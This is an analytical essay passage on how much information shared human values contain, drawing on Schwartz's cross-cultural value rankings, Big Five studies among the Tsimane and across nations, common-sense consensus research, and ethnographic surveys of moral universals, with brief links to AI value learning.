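The first part, the average profile, disappears when researchers compute correlations, as it does in factor analysis. They remove the second part separately by subtracting each person's mean rating from all of that person's answers, usually because they suspect that some people simply tick high numbers. This is also called centring, but it doesn't remove the common ranking. Somebody who rates honesty 6 and wealth 2 has a mean of 4, so the centred ratings are +2 and −2, and honesty is still four points ahead.

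Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, found that this second step removes the largest single difference between people. In five samples, people's mean ratings correlated between 0.978 and 0.995 with their scores on the first principal component, which accounted for 27 to 46 per cent of the variation. They argue that part of this difference is real, because some people may live by their values more than others do. This component is different from the one that Kim and You described, which resembles the average profile and appears when researchers have not subtracted the average of each question.

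### The ranking that most groups share

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, returned to average value ratings, noting that researchers, themselves included, had looked almost exclusively at differences. They used 13 national samples that were at least roughly representative, although several covered a single city or group, such as factory workers in Shanghai. They then checked the results against about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 students in 54, which brought the total to 63 nations. To adjust for national differences in how people use the rating scale, they shifted each sample's ratings to a common mean of about 4.

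| Type | 13 national samples | Teachers, 56 nations | Students, 54 nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
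| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

Benevolence comes first in all three columns, self-direction and universalism come next, and power comes last. An average could produce this order even if few nations followed it, so Schwartz and Bardi correlated each sample's ten ratings with the average of the other samples of the same type. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the national samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. Across all three sets, 83 per cent of the correlations were at least 0.80. Chile had the lowest correlation among the national samples, at 0.80.

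Countries agree most on which value types are least important. In the national samples, the averages for the top seven types lie within one point of each other, while power, tradition and stimulation rank lowest. These three account for more than 60 per cent of the variance among the ten averages, so a country's ranking that puts them at the bottom will correlate well with the common ranking even if it orders the other seven somewhat differently.

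Some samples did not fit the common ranking. In every black African sample, the average person rated conformity highest and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. The African samples resembled one another closely, with mean correlations of 0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students, but their mean correlations with the common ranking were only 0.80 and 0.73. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that in large, crowded, hierarchical households people need firm norms to get along, and children get little privacy in which to develop independence. Unreliable answers may also have contributed, since six samples, from Fiji, Thailand and three African countries, gave less orderly answers to the questionnaire, which is very abstract.

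People might also exaggerate how much they care about respectable values. Schwartz and Bardi respond that ratings on the survey predict behaviour such as voting, religious observance and choice of career, and that in Finland and Israel, people who tended to present themselves favourably did not give systematically higher ratings. But this evidence is about differences between people. If everyone overstated their benevolence by the same amount, the ratings would predict behaviour just as well and the common ranking would still be wrong.

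The choice of questions also matters somewhat. When Schwartz and Bardi randomly split the questions for each type of value into two halves, the two sets of averages correlated 0.82, after a correction for the shorter questionnaires. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* found the typical adult ranking of values in 3,088 children aged seven to eleven from six countries, using a picture-based questionnaire.

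Schwartz and Bardi's example of how to read a culture shows what researchers miss when they look only at differences. They subtracted the worldwide teacher averages from the ratings of 149 teachers in Singapore. Tradition stood out most, at 0.56 points above average, followed by security and conformity, and they concluded that the average teacher there holds very conservative values. This is reasonable as a comparison with other countries. But benevolence hardly stands out, at 0.01 points below average, although these teachers rated it second of the ten types and tradition seventh. Someone who wanted to act on what Singapore's teachers care about, but knew only how the teachers differ from those elsewhere, would put tradition first and might ignore benevolence altogether.

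### From averages to individuals

Averages of large groups can agree almost perfectly while the people in them don't. Suppose that everybody's ten ratings are the common profile plus personal departures, which are independent of one another and have a standard deviation of σ points. Let s be the standard deviation of the ten common averages, which is about 0.75 in the national samples. The average of n people then correlates with the common profile at roughly

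r = s / √(s² + σ²/n)

If σ is one point, a sample of 200 people correlates above 0.99 with the common profile, a single person correlates with it at about 0.60, and two random people correlate with each other at only about 0.36. One point is an illustrative assumption, but any plausible figure gives the same pattern. Nations do differ. Their samples correlate with the common profile at about 0.92 on average, whereas the formula predicts above 0.99 for samples drawn from one worldwide population.

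Most disagreement about values is between people in the same country, and national averages hide it. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, by Hanel, Maio and colleagues, starts from the earlier finding that values vary clearly more within countries than between them. In *Human values and value instantiations*, Hanel (2016) compared groups such as the more and less educated, or people of different nations, on 22 measures of values, trust and moral attitudes. Using data from 86,272 people, he found that two groups were on average more than 90 per cent similar. Two groups can overlap almost completely because each contains the same wide range of opinions, so two individuals may be much less similar than that.

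There is better evidence that individuals agree on the values near the top of the ranking. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) used three large survey datasets, the biggest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries, to measure how much individuals within countries share values and how much countries differ. Values concerning autonomy, relatedness and competence were rated as highly important, with high consensus, everywhere. Hedonism is at the other extreme, and Schwartz and Bardi give pleasure as an example of a value whose importance people disagree about.

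None of the 327 British psychology students in one of Borg and Bardi's samples opposed any of the 57 values they rated. Their 18,639 ratings did not include a single −1, the answer for a value one opposes. This complete agreement is not very surprising, since the students were similar and most people consider the listed values good, but neither a ranking nor a correlation would show it.

### How much the questionnaire can hold

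One answer on a nine-point scale carries at most log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so a complete questionnaire of 57 answers carries at most about 180 bits (23 bytes) per person. A ranking of the ten types carries at most about 22 bits, since there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders and log₂ of that number is about 22.

Both figures are upper limits. If someone never uses −1, their answers take only 3 bits each, or 171 in all, and a good code would need fewer still because answers to related questions tend to be correlated. The average profile can take somewhat more bits than one person's answers, because an average over thousands of people need not be a whole number. Recording all 57 averages to a tenth of a point would take up to about 360 bits. Adding the African ranking as a second standard pattern would take at most another 22 bits.

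Even these few bits may not all be independent facts. Schwartz and Bardi try to explain the ranking by three needs of a society, in order of importance: cooperation within close groups, people who are motivated to work and solve problems, and some satisfaction of selfish desires. In their account, benevolence ranks first because it serves the first need, and power ranks last because it harms the first and serves mainly the third. If this is right, somebody who understood how societies work could derive much of the ranking. But Schwartz and Bardi devised the explanation after they knew the order, and they call it tentative.

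The common ranking is shared content that the two dimensions leave out, but it is very small. Yudkowsky's imaginary definition of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, more than 40 times as much as a whole questionnaire, so adding the ranking back gives almost no support to the view that human values are complex.

If people's shared values do contain a great deal of information, nearly all of it must be either in values that the survey leaves out or in the meanings of its words. The 180 bits are a limit on the information in the answers given the meaning of the questions, so they are a conditional complexity in the sense defined earlier. Respondents already know what honesty is. Without that knowledge, the completed questionnaire would be 57 numbers beside 57 unknown labels, and nobody could use it to tell an honest act from a dishonest one.

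### The test for missing values

Schwartz and his colleagues checked whether the survey leaves anything out. Researchers in 18 countries added up to six values each that were important in their culture and seemed to be missing. Schwartz explains in *Basic Human Values* that the researchers decided beforehand which of the ten types each addition should belong to, then looked at its correlations. The additions correlated with the expected types, and no new type emerged.

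In Schwartz's 1994 report on this kind of test, for example, chastity landed in the region for tradition and "clever" in the region for achievement. The one partial exception came from Poland, where four values about good citizenship formed a small region of their own among teachers but fell within security among students. Schwartz also looked for large empty areas on the maps, which might show where a type was missing, and found none. But he wrote in 1994 that these results provide "no definitive proof", and *Basic Human Values* says that no definitive test is possible.

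A more specific problem is that a test by correlation cannot find a value on which everyone agrees. Suppose a researcher adds "not being tortured" to the survey, and all 200 respondents rate it 7. An item without variance has no correlations, so the program cannot place it on the map. If four people rate it 6 instead, the program can place it, but its position depends entirely on how those four people rated the other values. Looking for empty areas on the map would not reveal the missing value, because a value without variance would not have filled one.

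The test also doesn't measure how many separate facts a type contains. People who value tradition tend to value chastity, so chastity adds content without adding a new direction in which people differ. Somebody who had learned only that tradition means respect for inherited customs could not work out that those customs include rules about sex, let alone what the rules are. A thousand such additions could all fit within the ten regions, and an outsider might still have to learn each one separately.

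Schwartz and Bardi left eleven of the 56 values out of their ranking because their positions on the map varied too much between countries. These included "healthy", "true friendship", "mature love" and "meaning in life". Health and friendship are both on Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake. "Healthy" fell in the region for security in little more than half of the samples. Schwartz infers that such values mean different things in different places, which may be true. But if nearly everyone prizes health, there is little variation to correlate with other values, and chance could move it around the map in the same way. The absence of these values from the ranking is therefore not evidence of how much people care about them.

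A universal value would be easy to spot because its mean rating would be close to 7, with almost no spread. This check needs no new statistics, but it works only for values included in the questionnaire.

### What the words stand for

Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018) studied the meanings of value words directly in *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, asking people how similar values are instead of how important they are. In their first study, 109 psychology students rated the similarity of all 120 pairs of 16 values, such as wealth and equality, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (extremely similar). The researchers averaged the ratings and drew a map from them. Across seven studies with 1,086 participants in Britain and Brazil, the maps broadly matched Schwartz's circle.

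A map of averaged similarity judgements does not depend on differences between people. It describes something the respondents have in common, and two dimensions still fit it fairly well. This matters for the claim that few dimensions only describe differences between people, and it is some evidence for the view that values are simple. However, the map shows only which values resemble which. Honesty is near helpfulness and far from wealth, but someone could know its exact position without knowing whether it is honest to keep quiet about a surprise party.

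Hanel, Maio and colleagues studied what value words mean to people more directly by asking students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom for concrete examples of values. They wanted to know whether countries differ more in the behaviour people associate with a value than in how important people think it is. They found some meaningful differences between countries, but people within each country varied more. In his thesis, Hanel followed up one of these differences, a tendency to connect creativity with art and not with science, which was stronger in Britain than in Brazil. Whether it appeared seemed to depend on how he presented art and science to participants.

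In another experiment, participants could identify which value an example of behaviour illustrated, even when only people from another country had come up with the example or the researchers had invented it. Participants evidently shared more than a stock of familiar examples, since they could apply a word like "helpfulness" to behaviour that nobody in their own country had mentioned. The 180 bits include none of this shared understanding. Hanel and colleagues did not try to measure how much information it contains, and their result is equally consistent with a short general rule for recognising help and a vast number of separately learned cases.

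## Personality traits: the number of factors depends on the society and the questions

Psychologists can divide Schwartz's circle into two, four, ten or 19 values, depending on how much detail they want. Researchers who study personality, the fairly stable ways in which people think, feel and behave, have settled more firmly on five traits. The five-factor model, or Big Five, scores a person on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low) and openness (curiosity and imagination). Traits are not values, but psychologists find both by similar methods, and if any number of factors is a fact about human nature, five is the best candidate. *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, by Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues, reports that tests in more than 50 societies on six continents have supported the model. Some researchers call it a "biologically based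 human universal".

### Words for telling people apart

Psychologists found the five factors in people's ratings of personality rather than deriving them from a theory of the mind. They started from the English words for personality, assuming that a language has a word for every difference in character that matters to its speakers. They had people rate themselves or others on these words and ran factor analyses on the ratings. *Bounded personality diversity boosts collective intelligence* (2026) points out that theoretical explanations of the factors came later, and that psychologists still don't agree on one.

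Factor analysis removes what people have in common by subtracting the average, but the vocabulary of trait words had already left much of it out. We call people "shy" or "lazy" because others aren't. English has no common adjective for a person who wants to avoid being burned, since it would apply to everybody. *Niche diversity can explain cross-cultural differences in personality structure* (Smaldino and colleagues, 2019) connects trait words with their usefulness for predicting behaviour, and a word that fits everyone equally well doesn't help us predict how one person will differ from another. A questionnaire built from trait words is less likely to include anything universal than the survey by Schwartz, who started from needs that all people have and included values that almost everybody endorses.

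The factors also change when researchers start from trait words in a language other than English. Openness often doesn't appear. Several studies have found more than five factors, and a study in China found a separate factor for tradition. In Italy, translated questionnaires produce a neuroticism factor, but studies of Italian trait words don't. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, two leading defenders of the five-factor model, reply that adjectives don't cover all traits, so researchers who rely on them confuse personality with the language people use to describe it. They may be right, but the five factors were first found using English adjectives.

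Gurven and colleagues mention that the five-factor structure is noticeable even in zoo employees' ratings of captive chimpanzees. Perhaps the structure comes partly from how humans judge others. If both species really have this structure, it leaves out most of what distinguishes a human mind from a chimpanzee's.

### Two factors among the Tsimane

Most tests of the model used literate people in cities, often students. Gurven and colleagues tested it on the Tsimane, who farm, hunt and fish in the Bolivian lowlands. About a quarter of Tsimane adults can read. The researchers translated a standard 44-item questionnaire, which was difficult. The Tsimane language has no word for "enthusiasm", for example, so "radiates enthusiasm" became a phrase about showing others whatever you want to show. They dropped an item about having an active imagination because they couldn't find a phrase that people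 understood consistently. An interviewer then read the other 43 items aloud to 632 adults, who answered on a five-point scale illustrated with drawings.

The five factors did not appear among the Tsimane. Their factors averaged 0.62 on an index of similarity to those of American students, where 0.90 counts as a good match. Only two factors were coherent. One, which the team called prosociality, combined sociability with kindness. The other, industriousness, included being energetic, thorough and persevering. These two scored 0.88 and 0.83 on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to a group of questions are related. The remaining factors all fell well short of the usual threshold of 0.70. When 430 adults rated their husbands or wives instead of themselves, two coherent factors again stood out.

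### Why more roles could mean more factors

Smaldino and colleagues, including Gurven, offer the niche diversity hypothesis as a possible explanation. A niche is a social or economic role that rewards particular traits. People's traits should come in a few common combinations in a society with few niches, while almost any combination may suit some role in a society with many.

They tested this reasoning in a simulation. Each simulated person starts with K traits, which are random numbers between 0 and 1. The society has M niches, and each niche has a random ideal value for every trait. People take turns to join the niche closest to their own traits, among those that still have room. Each of their traits then moves towards the niche's ideal:

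t ← t + p(τ − t)

Here t is the person's trait value, τ is the niche's ideal value, and p is plasticity, the fraction of the gap between t and τ that the person closes. With p at 0.9, a person who starts at 0.2 in a niche with an ideal of 0.8 ends up at 0.74.

In the simplest case, with two niches and p at 1, everyone ends up with one of two profiles. If one role rewards patience and caution while the other rewards haste and daring, you can predict how daring people are, and all their other traits, from how patient they are. Every trait is perfectly correlated with every other, so one factor describes all the variation. Three profiles lie in a plane, so they need at most two factors, and M profiles need at most M − 1. When people adapt only partly, their original temperaments blur this pattern, but in runs with 1,000 people and 50 traits, the number of factors still rose as Smaldino and colleagues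 increased the number of niches from two to 100.

The simulated people are equally complex in the two-niche and hundred-niche societies. They all have 50 traits and follow the same rule, and only the number of roles differs.

Real people change roles, occupy several at once and influence one another. The assumption that ideal profiles are random is also doubtful, since many different jobs reward reliability. But the model makes predictions that researchers can check.

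### The test in 115 nations

In *Niche Diversity Predicts Personality Structure Across 115 Nations* (2022), Durkee, Lukaszewski and colleagues used answers from 685,089 people who had taken a 50-item personality test online. They estimated each nation's niche diversity from the variety of its exports, the share of its people living in cities, and the Human Development Index, which combines education, income and life expectancy.

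To count dimensions, they used a measure that can take fractional values. Let sᵢ be the share of the total variance that lies along the i-th principal component. The effective dimensionality is

n = 2^H, where H = Σ sᵢ · log₂(1/sᵢ)

This is Shannon's entropy formula applied to shares of variance, so it doesn't measure the information in a person's personality. n is 5 when five components have equal shares of the variance, and 1 when a single component has all of it. If one component has 40 per cent and four others have 15 per cent each, n is about 4.5.

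The average nation scored 4.47. Nations one standard deviation higher in niche diversity had, on average, 0.13 more dimensions. This association remained when Durkee and colleagues controlled for 11 other national characteristics, including region, English proficiency, homicide and the tendency to agree with any statement. The test was only in English, but the association also held among the 42 nations where English is an official language. A second prediction was that people in nations with more niches would vary more on each trait. Smaldino and colleagues had found this in an earlier sample of 55 nations, but Durkee and colleagues found no reliable relationship. They suggest that similar levels of the same traits may be useful in many niches.

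The result supports the hypothesis, but the effect is small. Two nations two standard deviations apart in niche diversity would differ by about a quarter of a dimension, far less than the gap between five factors and two. The method may partly explain this, because Durkee and colleagues assumed the five factors and measured how much they overlapped in each country, so no nation could score above five. Their index of niche diversity is also hard to separate from development in general, since it correlates at 0.94 with the Human Development Index.

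### Or is it bad measurement?

People with little schooling may find personality questionnaires harder to answer. Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations*, examined surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries, most of them conducted face to face. ("WEIRD" stands for western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They compared 15 questions across datasets. Only two datasets had every question grouped with the factor it was supposed to measure, and the average similarity to American factors was 0.73. The average similarity was 0.90 among 198,356 people from 14 of these countries who had taken the test on a website, so national culture is unlikely to be the main reason for the poor survey results. Laajaj and colleagues attribute those results to habits such as agreeing with everything,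 the influence of interviewers, and low education. Park and colleagues (2022), in a study of 10,560 people from 28 countries, also found that for three of the five traits, questions meant to measure the same trait correlated less strongly with each other in non-Western samples.

But the comparison with website users has a weakness. These users were young, highly educated volunteers who probably had a wider choice of roles than most people in the face-to-face surveys. A graduate in Bogotá may live more like a graduate in Chicago than like a farmer elsewhere in Colombia. The niche diversity hypothesis would therefore also predict that the five factors fit website users better.

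Gurven and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. Tsimane who had been to school matched the American factors slightly less well than those who had not, at 0.58 against 0.63. The Tsimane agreed indiscriminately about as often as Germans with little formal education, and correcting for this didn't improve the match. When 34 people answered again a year later, their prosociality scores correlated at 0.74 with their earlier ones, higher than for any of the Big Five. Careless answers would not be this stable, though answers from people who habitually describe themselves favourably could be.

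Other results favour the measurement explanation. Removing the 16 reverse-scored questions, such as "is shy" for extraversion, raised the match with American factors from 0.62 to 0.76. Even the Tsimane who had been to school mostly had little schooling, since the average for the whole sample was 1.2 years. Poor measurement probably accounts for some of the gap between five factors and two, but nobody has shown how much. Interviewers can't as easily explain the differences between nations in Durkee and colleagues' data, because everyone took the same test online.

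Under either explanation, the number of factors is a poor measure of what the species shares. It would depend on how a society divides its work if niche diversity matters, or on who answers the questions and how if measurement does. Like Tooby and Cosmides, Gurven and colleagues suggest that one evolved design could adjust people's traits to their circumstances. For example, stronger men tend to be more extraverted, and genes that affect both traits don't fully explain this. People would then share the rule for adjusting, even when the number of factors changes.

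The Big Five do reflect something biological. Dolan (2026), a news article on PsyPost, reports on a study of over a million people that linked 1,260 places in the genome to Big Five scores, with associations that held across countries and within families. But scoring people on five traits and finding genes for each doesn't show that five is the right number of traits. The genetic differences also far outnumber the scores they affect.

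### What five scores leave out

The five factors are incomplete even as a description of differences. Personality psychologists divide each factor into narrower "facets", such as orderliness within conscientiousness, and the facets into still narrower "nuances", which they usually measure with single questions. Answers to individual questions add to what the five scores predict about people's lives.

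René Mõttus, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh, and his colleagues have found that single questions predict outcomes better than the five factors do. In *Leveraging a more nuanced view of personality*, they predicted ten outcomes. The five factors explained a median of 4.2 per cent of the variance, facets 5.9 and single questions 9.7. Stewart, Mõttus and colleagues (2022), in *The finer details?*, found a smaller gain across 53 outcomes in 6,126 people, from 16.6 per cent with the five factors to 18.0 with facets and 20.9 with questions. They trained their models on some of the people and tested them on others, because a model with more predictors always fits its training data at least as well.

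Those 53 outcomes were self-reported, so a question could predict an outcome just because the two are worded alike. Studying deaths avoids this problem. Stephan, Sutin and colleagues (2025), in *Personality nuances and mortality risk*, followed more than 22,000 Americans for 6 to 28 years after they rated themselves on up to 26 adjectives. "Active" and "talkative" both count towards extraversion, but people one standard deviation higher on "active" had a death rate about 21 per cent lower, while "talkative" had no clear association with mortality. Averaging the two would hide this difference. Some of the link with "active" probably reflects health, since it shrank when the team accounted for illness, exercise and similar factors.

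Adding a single adjective to its factor improved the prediction of mortality only a little, but all the adjectives together predicted it better than the five factors did. Mõttus, a co-author, told Euronews (2025) that the prediction "basically doubles". The useful information is spread thinly over many questions, much as information about geographic origin is spread across Europeans' genomes.

The leftover term in the factor model mixes measurement error with whatever is specific to one question. Repeating the test or asking a friend to describe the same person helps to separate them, because random error won't recur in the second set of answers. Allik, Henry and de Vries (2026), in *The effects of specific and common variance on test–retest and self-other correlations*, criticise the method used in earlier work on nuances and return to the standard definitions. Questions in the same facet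 had nearly twice as much common variance as specific variance. Yet the specific variance contributed much more to the agreement between two tests, and between people's descriptions of themselves and other people's descriptions of them. Test designers try to minimise specific variance, so they have been removing some of the most reliable information about how individuals differ.

*Nuanced HEXACO*, a meta-analysis of research with a six-factor questionnaire, suggests that there may be hundreds of valid nuances, which would make personality "far higher dimensional than previously thought". This casts doubt on the idea that people differ in only a few ways, but not on the usefulness of a few factors as a summary. Hundreds of nuances would still amount to little information, since 300 of them, recorded to two bits each, would take at most 600 bits, or 75 bytes, per person.

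### How many factors to keep

An analysis of 43 questions can produce up to 43 principal components, which together account for all the variance. Reporting fewer means choosing how much variance to discard. A common rule is to keep every component that accounts for more variance than an average question, which gives 11 for the Tsimane. The table shows how much of the variance in their self-descriptions each choice would keep.

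| Components kept | Share of variance | Reason to stop there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Later components are much smaller |
| 2 | 26% | Only two groups of questions are coherent |
| 5 | 38% | Comparison with the five-factor model |
| 11 | at least 52% | Each explains more than an average question |
| 43 | 100% | Nothing is left out |

*How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?* found a single general factor among the Tsimane, so published analyses of one small society support both one factor and two. The best number of factors also depends on what they are used for. *Machine‐Learning Decomposition Identifies a Big Two Structure in Human Personality* (2026) found that two dimensions best predicted measurements of the brain, while neuroticism and openness, from the Big Five, had their own strengths in predicting emotional and cognitive characteristics. A set of 26 adjectives predicts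 how long people live better than five factors do.

Even all 43 components leave out the Tsimane respondents' average answers. The highest average, 4.56 out of 5, was for staying calm in tense situations. This fits Gurven and colleagues' report that the Tsimane think it proper to be easygoing and to avoid showing anger. In one check, the team removed this question and eight others with very high or low averages, in case people had answered them to make a good impression. They added that, after 12 years of living with the Tsimane, they would have expected at least five of these averages.

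## Judgements that value questionnaires do not ask about

The questionnaire that the Tsimane answered included a question about staying calm, so their agreement showed up in the averages, but most of what people want never appears on a questionnaire. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) writes that he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. No survey covers scorpions, and the cousin may never have had to run away from one, so neither answers nor behaviour would have revealed the preference.

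De Font-Reaulx's definition of a person's values includes any judgement they would make about an outcome on encountering it, even if they have never thought about it. By this definition, people have values about machines that nobody has invented and disasters that have never happened. An AI that can affect such things has to predict these values from a small sample of what people say and do, a task he calls the value generalization problem.

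A list of values would never end if it included judgements as specific as not wanting a scorpion in the kitchen, or two scorpions in the bedroom. But a long list need not contain much information. One rule about scorpions may cover all these cases, and a rule about getting hurt may cover scorpions, wasps and broken glass. The amount of information in shared values therefore depends on how many judgements people agree on and how short a description could generate them.

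### How tests lose the questions everyone agrees on

Psychologists who build a questionnaire usually write more questions than they need, try them out on a sample of people, and keep the ones that help tell those people apart. A standard check is to correlate people's answers to each question with their total scores on the others. A common rule of thumb is to discard a question if the correlation is below about 0.3.

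A question that nearly everybody answers the same way does badly on this check. If a share p of people say yes to a yes-or-no question, the variance of the answers is p(1 − p), which is greatest when people split evenly and zero when they all agree. A small variance also limits the correlation. The last column of the table gives the highest possible correlation, assuming that total scores follow a bell curve. This maximum is reached when everybody above a certain score says yes and everybody below it says no. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) reports the shares of people who agreed with the first three statements. The shares for the scorpion are assumptions.

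| Statement | Share agreeing | Variance | Highest possible correlation with the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eighty percent of success is showing up | 57% | 0.245 | 0.79 |
| Experience is imperative to run a country | 86% | 0.118 | 0.64 |
| An accountant is good at mathematics and logic | 89% | 0.098 | 0.60 |
| I don't want a scorpion in my bedroom | 99% | 0.010 | 0.27 |
| The same, if everybody agrees | 100% | 0 | undefined |

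If 99 per cent of people agree on the answer to the scorpion question, it fails the check even if it works perfectly, and no real question works perfectly. The rule therefore removes questions even when agreement is well short of complete.

Leaving out questions that nearly everyone answers the same way is sensible when a test is meant to rank people. An examiner who wants to rank adults by their skill at arithmetic would waste a question by asking for 2 + 2. But the resulting questionnaire is a poor inventory of what people value, because it omits whatever they agree on most. Schwartz still found a common ranking partly because he chose his questions from a theory instead.

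The filter works the same way whether people agree on a vast number of things or a few dozen, so evidence that they agree on a vast number has to come from studies designed to measure agreement.

### How common is common sense?

Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts, two computational social scientists, published such a study in 2024. They collected 4,407 short claims that somebody had treated as obvious or had hoped others would see as obvious. Some came from databases that AI researchers use to teach machines common sense ("A ball is round"), and others from news articles, aphorisms and American campaign emails. Online participants wrote the rest. According to Nguyen and colleagues, who include Whiting and Watts, 2,046 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each judged 50 random claims, so each claim received about 23 judgements. The workers said whether they agreed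 with each claim and whether they thought most other people would.

If a share p of people agree with a claim, its consensus is

c = 2 · |p − ½|

which is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they all agree or all disagree. The claim's awareness, a, is the share of people who correctly predict what the majority thinks. The overall score, which Whiting and Watts call commonsensicality, is √(c · a). For example, 86 per cent of people agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, and 95 per cent expected most others to agree. This gives a consensus of 0.73 and an overall score of 0.83.

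The median claim scored 0.70, the score a claim would get if 80 per cent of people agreed with it and 82 per cent realised that most people did. Facts scored 9.4 percentage points higher on average than opinions, and claims about the physical world scored higher than claims about society. Philosophy, social science and religion scored lower than technology or geography, according to *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of slides by Liu (2024) for a university reading group. People therefore agreed less in the areas where one would look for values.

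Whiting and Watts also measured how many beliefs people hold in common by looking for groups whose members all gave the same answers about every claim in some set. Participants gave only 102,300 of the roughly nine million possible answers, so a statistical model predicted the rest. The search used 50 claims, ranging from very commonsensical to divisive. Liu reads the results as showing that only about 8 per cent of people shared a quarter of these claims, and almost nobody shared half. These figures are probably too high, because the model tended to overestimate agreement. *Commonsensicality*, a summary from the researchers' own laboratory, CSSLab, reports that most of the groups contained few people or few claims. Whiting concludes in Knowledge at Wharton that each person's idea of common sense may be unique to them.

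This is serious evidence against there being a long list of judgements that everybody accepts. Each of these claims had seemed obvious to somebody, but no sizeable group of people agreed on even half of a sample of them.

Sharing a set of claims is a demanding standard, though, because it requires the same answer to every claim in the set. Suppose that 82 per cent of people give the usual answer to each question, and that their departures from it are independent of one another. The share who give the usual answer to every claim in a given quarter of the 50 (12 or 13 claims) is then about 0.82^12.5, or 8 per cent. For 25 claims it is 0.7 per cent. Both numbers are close to what Whiting and Watts found. The comparison is rough, because the search could pick the claims people agreed on most, and because a match apparently also required the same prediction about other people. But it shows that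 a population can have a strong common profile even if nearly everybody departs from it somewhere. An AI that predicted the usual answer to all 50 questions would be right about 41 of them for an average person.

Those nine departures would also be a problem for the view that people differ in only a few ways. If they were independent, a factor analysis would find no factors shared among them and put them all in the leftover term, along with the nuances of personality that five scores don't capture.

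It is unclear how far the result applies to values. People rarely write down what nobody would dispute, and a campaign email or an aphorism has to be somewhat provocative. Somebody who rejects "Eighty percent of success is showing up" may only disagree with the percentage. The collection does contain dull preferences like the scorpion example, such as not wanting a low-paying job, but they are mixed in with thousands of other claims. The small number of judgements per claim also adds noise, since one careless answer among 23 lowers a claim's consensus from 1 to 0.91. When Nguyen and colleagues randomly split the participants in half, the claims' scores in the two halves correlated at only 0.60. On the other hand, nearly all the participants lived in the United States, and a worldwide sample would probably agree less.

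Nguyen and colleagues put the same questions to 35 language models, the newest being GPT-5, from August 2025. The highest correlation between any one model's commonsense scores for the claims and people's scores was 0.43. A weighted combination of all 35 models explained 36 per cent of the variation in the human scores, about as much as one half of the human sample would explain in the other (0.60² = 0.36). The models had therefore picked up much of the measurable pattern of agreement. But many of them answered yes or no with near certainty where people were divided, so anyone who relied on such a model to find out what everybody thinks would overestimate the consensus.

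### Seven morals in 60 societies

A study of Americans can't show whether agreement extends across cultures. Yudkowsky took his examples of universal features from Donald Brown's list. But Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, point out that Brown provides no data and that his entries are hypotheses. They tested their own theory, that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory to derive seven kinds of behaviour that the theory predicts every society will consider good: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property.

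The study used an archive of ethnographies covering 60 societies from all the main world regions. For each society, the archive had at least 1,200 pages of reliable description, and an anthropologist had lived there for more than a year. Searches for material on ethics and norms produced 3,460 paragraphs, and coders recorded whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed dominance.

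In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey to 256 societies by computer. They compiled a dictionary of words for each moral, such as "give-and-take" for reciprocity, and counted these words in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. They used the earlier coding to work out which word counts indicated that a moral was present. The table shows the share of societies in which each method detected each moral.

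| Moral | 60 societies, human coders | Same 60, computer | All 256, computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respect | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The computer's figures are much less reliable than the coders'. Among the 2,436 paragraphs used to compare the two methods, the coders found 138 about family values. The computer found 110 of these and wrongly picked out 469 others. Agreement between the two methods, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family. Part of the gap for bravery arose because the dictionary also covered generosity.

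Counting words also can't distinguish praise from indifference. Alfano and colleagues quote an ethnographer who wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of "brave, aggressive masculinity". A program that looks for words about bravery would find one in that sentence. Alfano and colleagues also found reports of Greek, Bedouin and Pashtun communities that admired successful thieves for their courage or skill. They interpret these cases as conflicts between two morals, with courage outweighing property. According to the Greek report, the theft remained illegal, which fits their interpretation.

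The human coding is better evidence, but agreement means something much weaker here than it did for Whiting and Watts. A single paragraph was enough for the coders to credit a society with a moral, and they counted even a mention of "property rights" as approval. Curry and colleagues could not measure how many members of a society held a moral, how strongly they held it, or which moral took priority when two conflicted. The coders also found more morals in societies with more paragraphs in the archive, so the low figure for fairness doesn't mean that most societies lack it. The anthropologists' vocabulary may also favour the theory. An anthropologist who calls a warrior brave has already praised him, and might have written "reckless" if the other villagers had disapproved.

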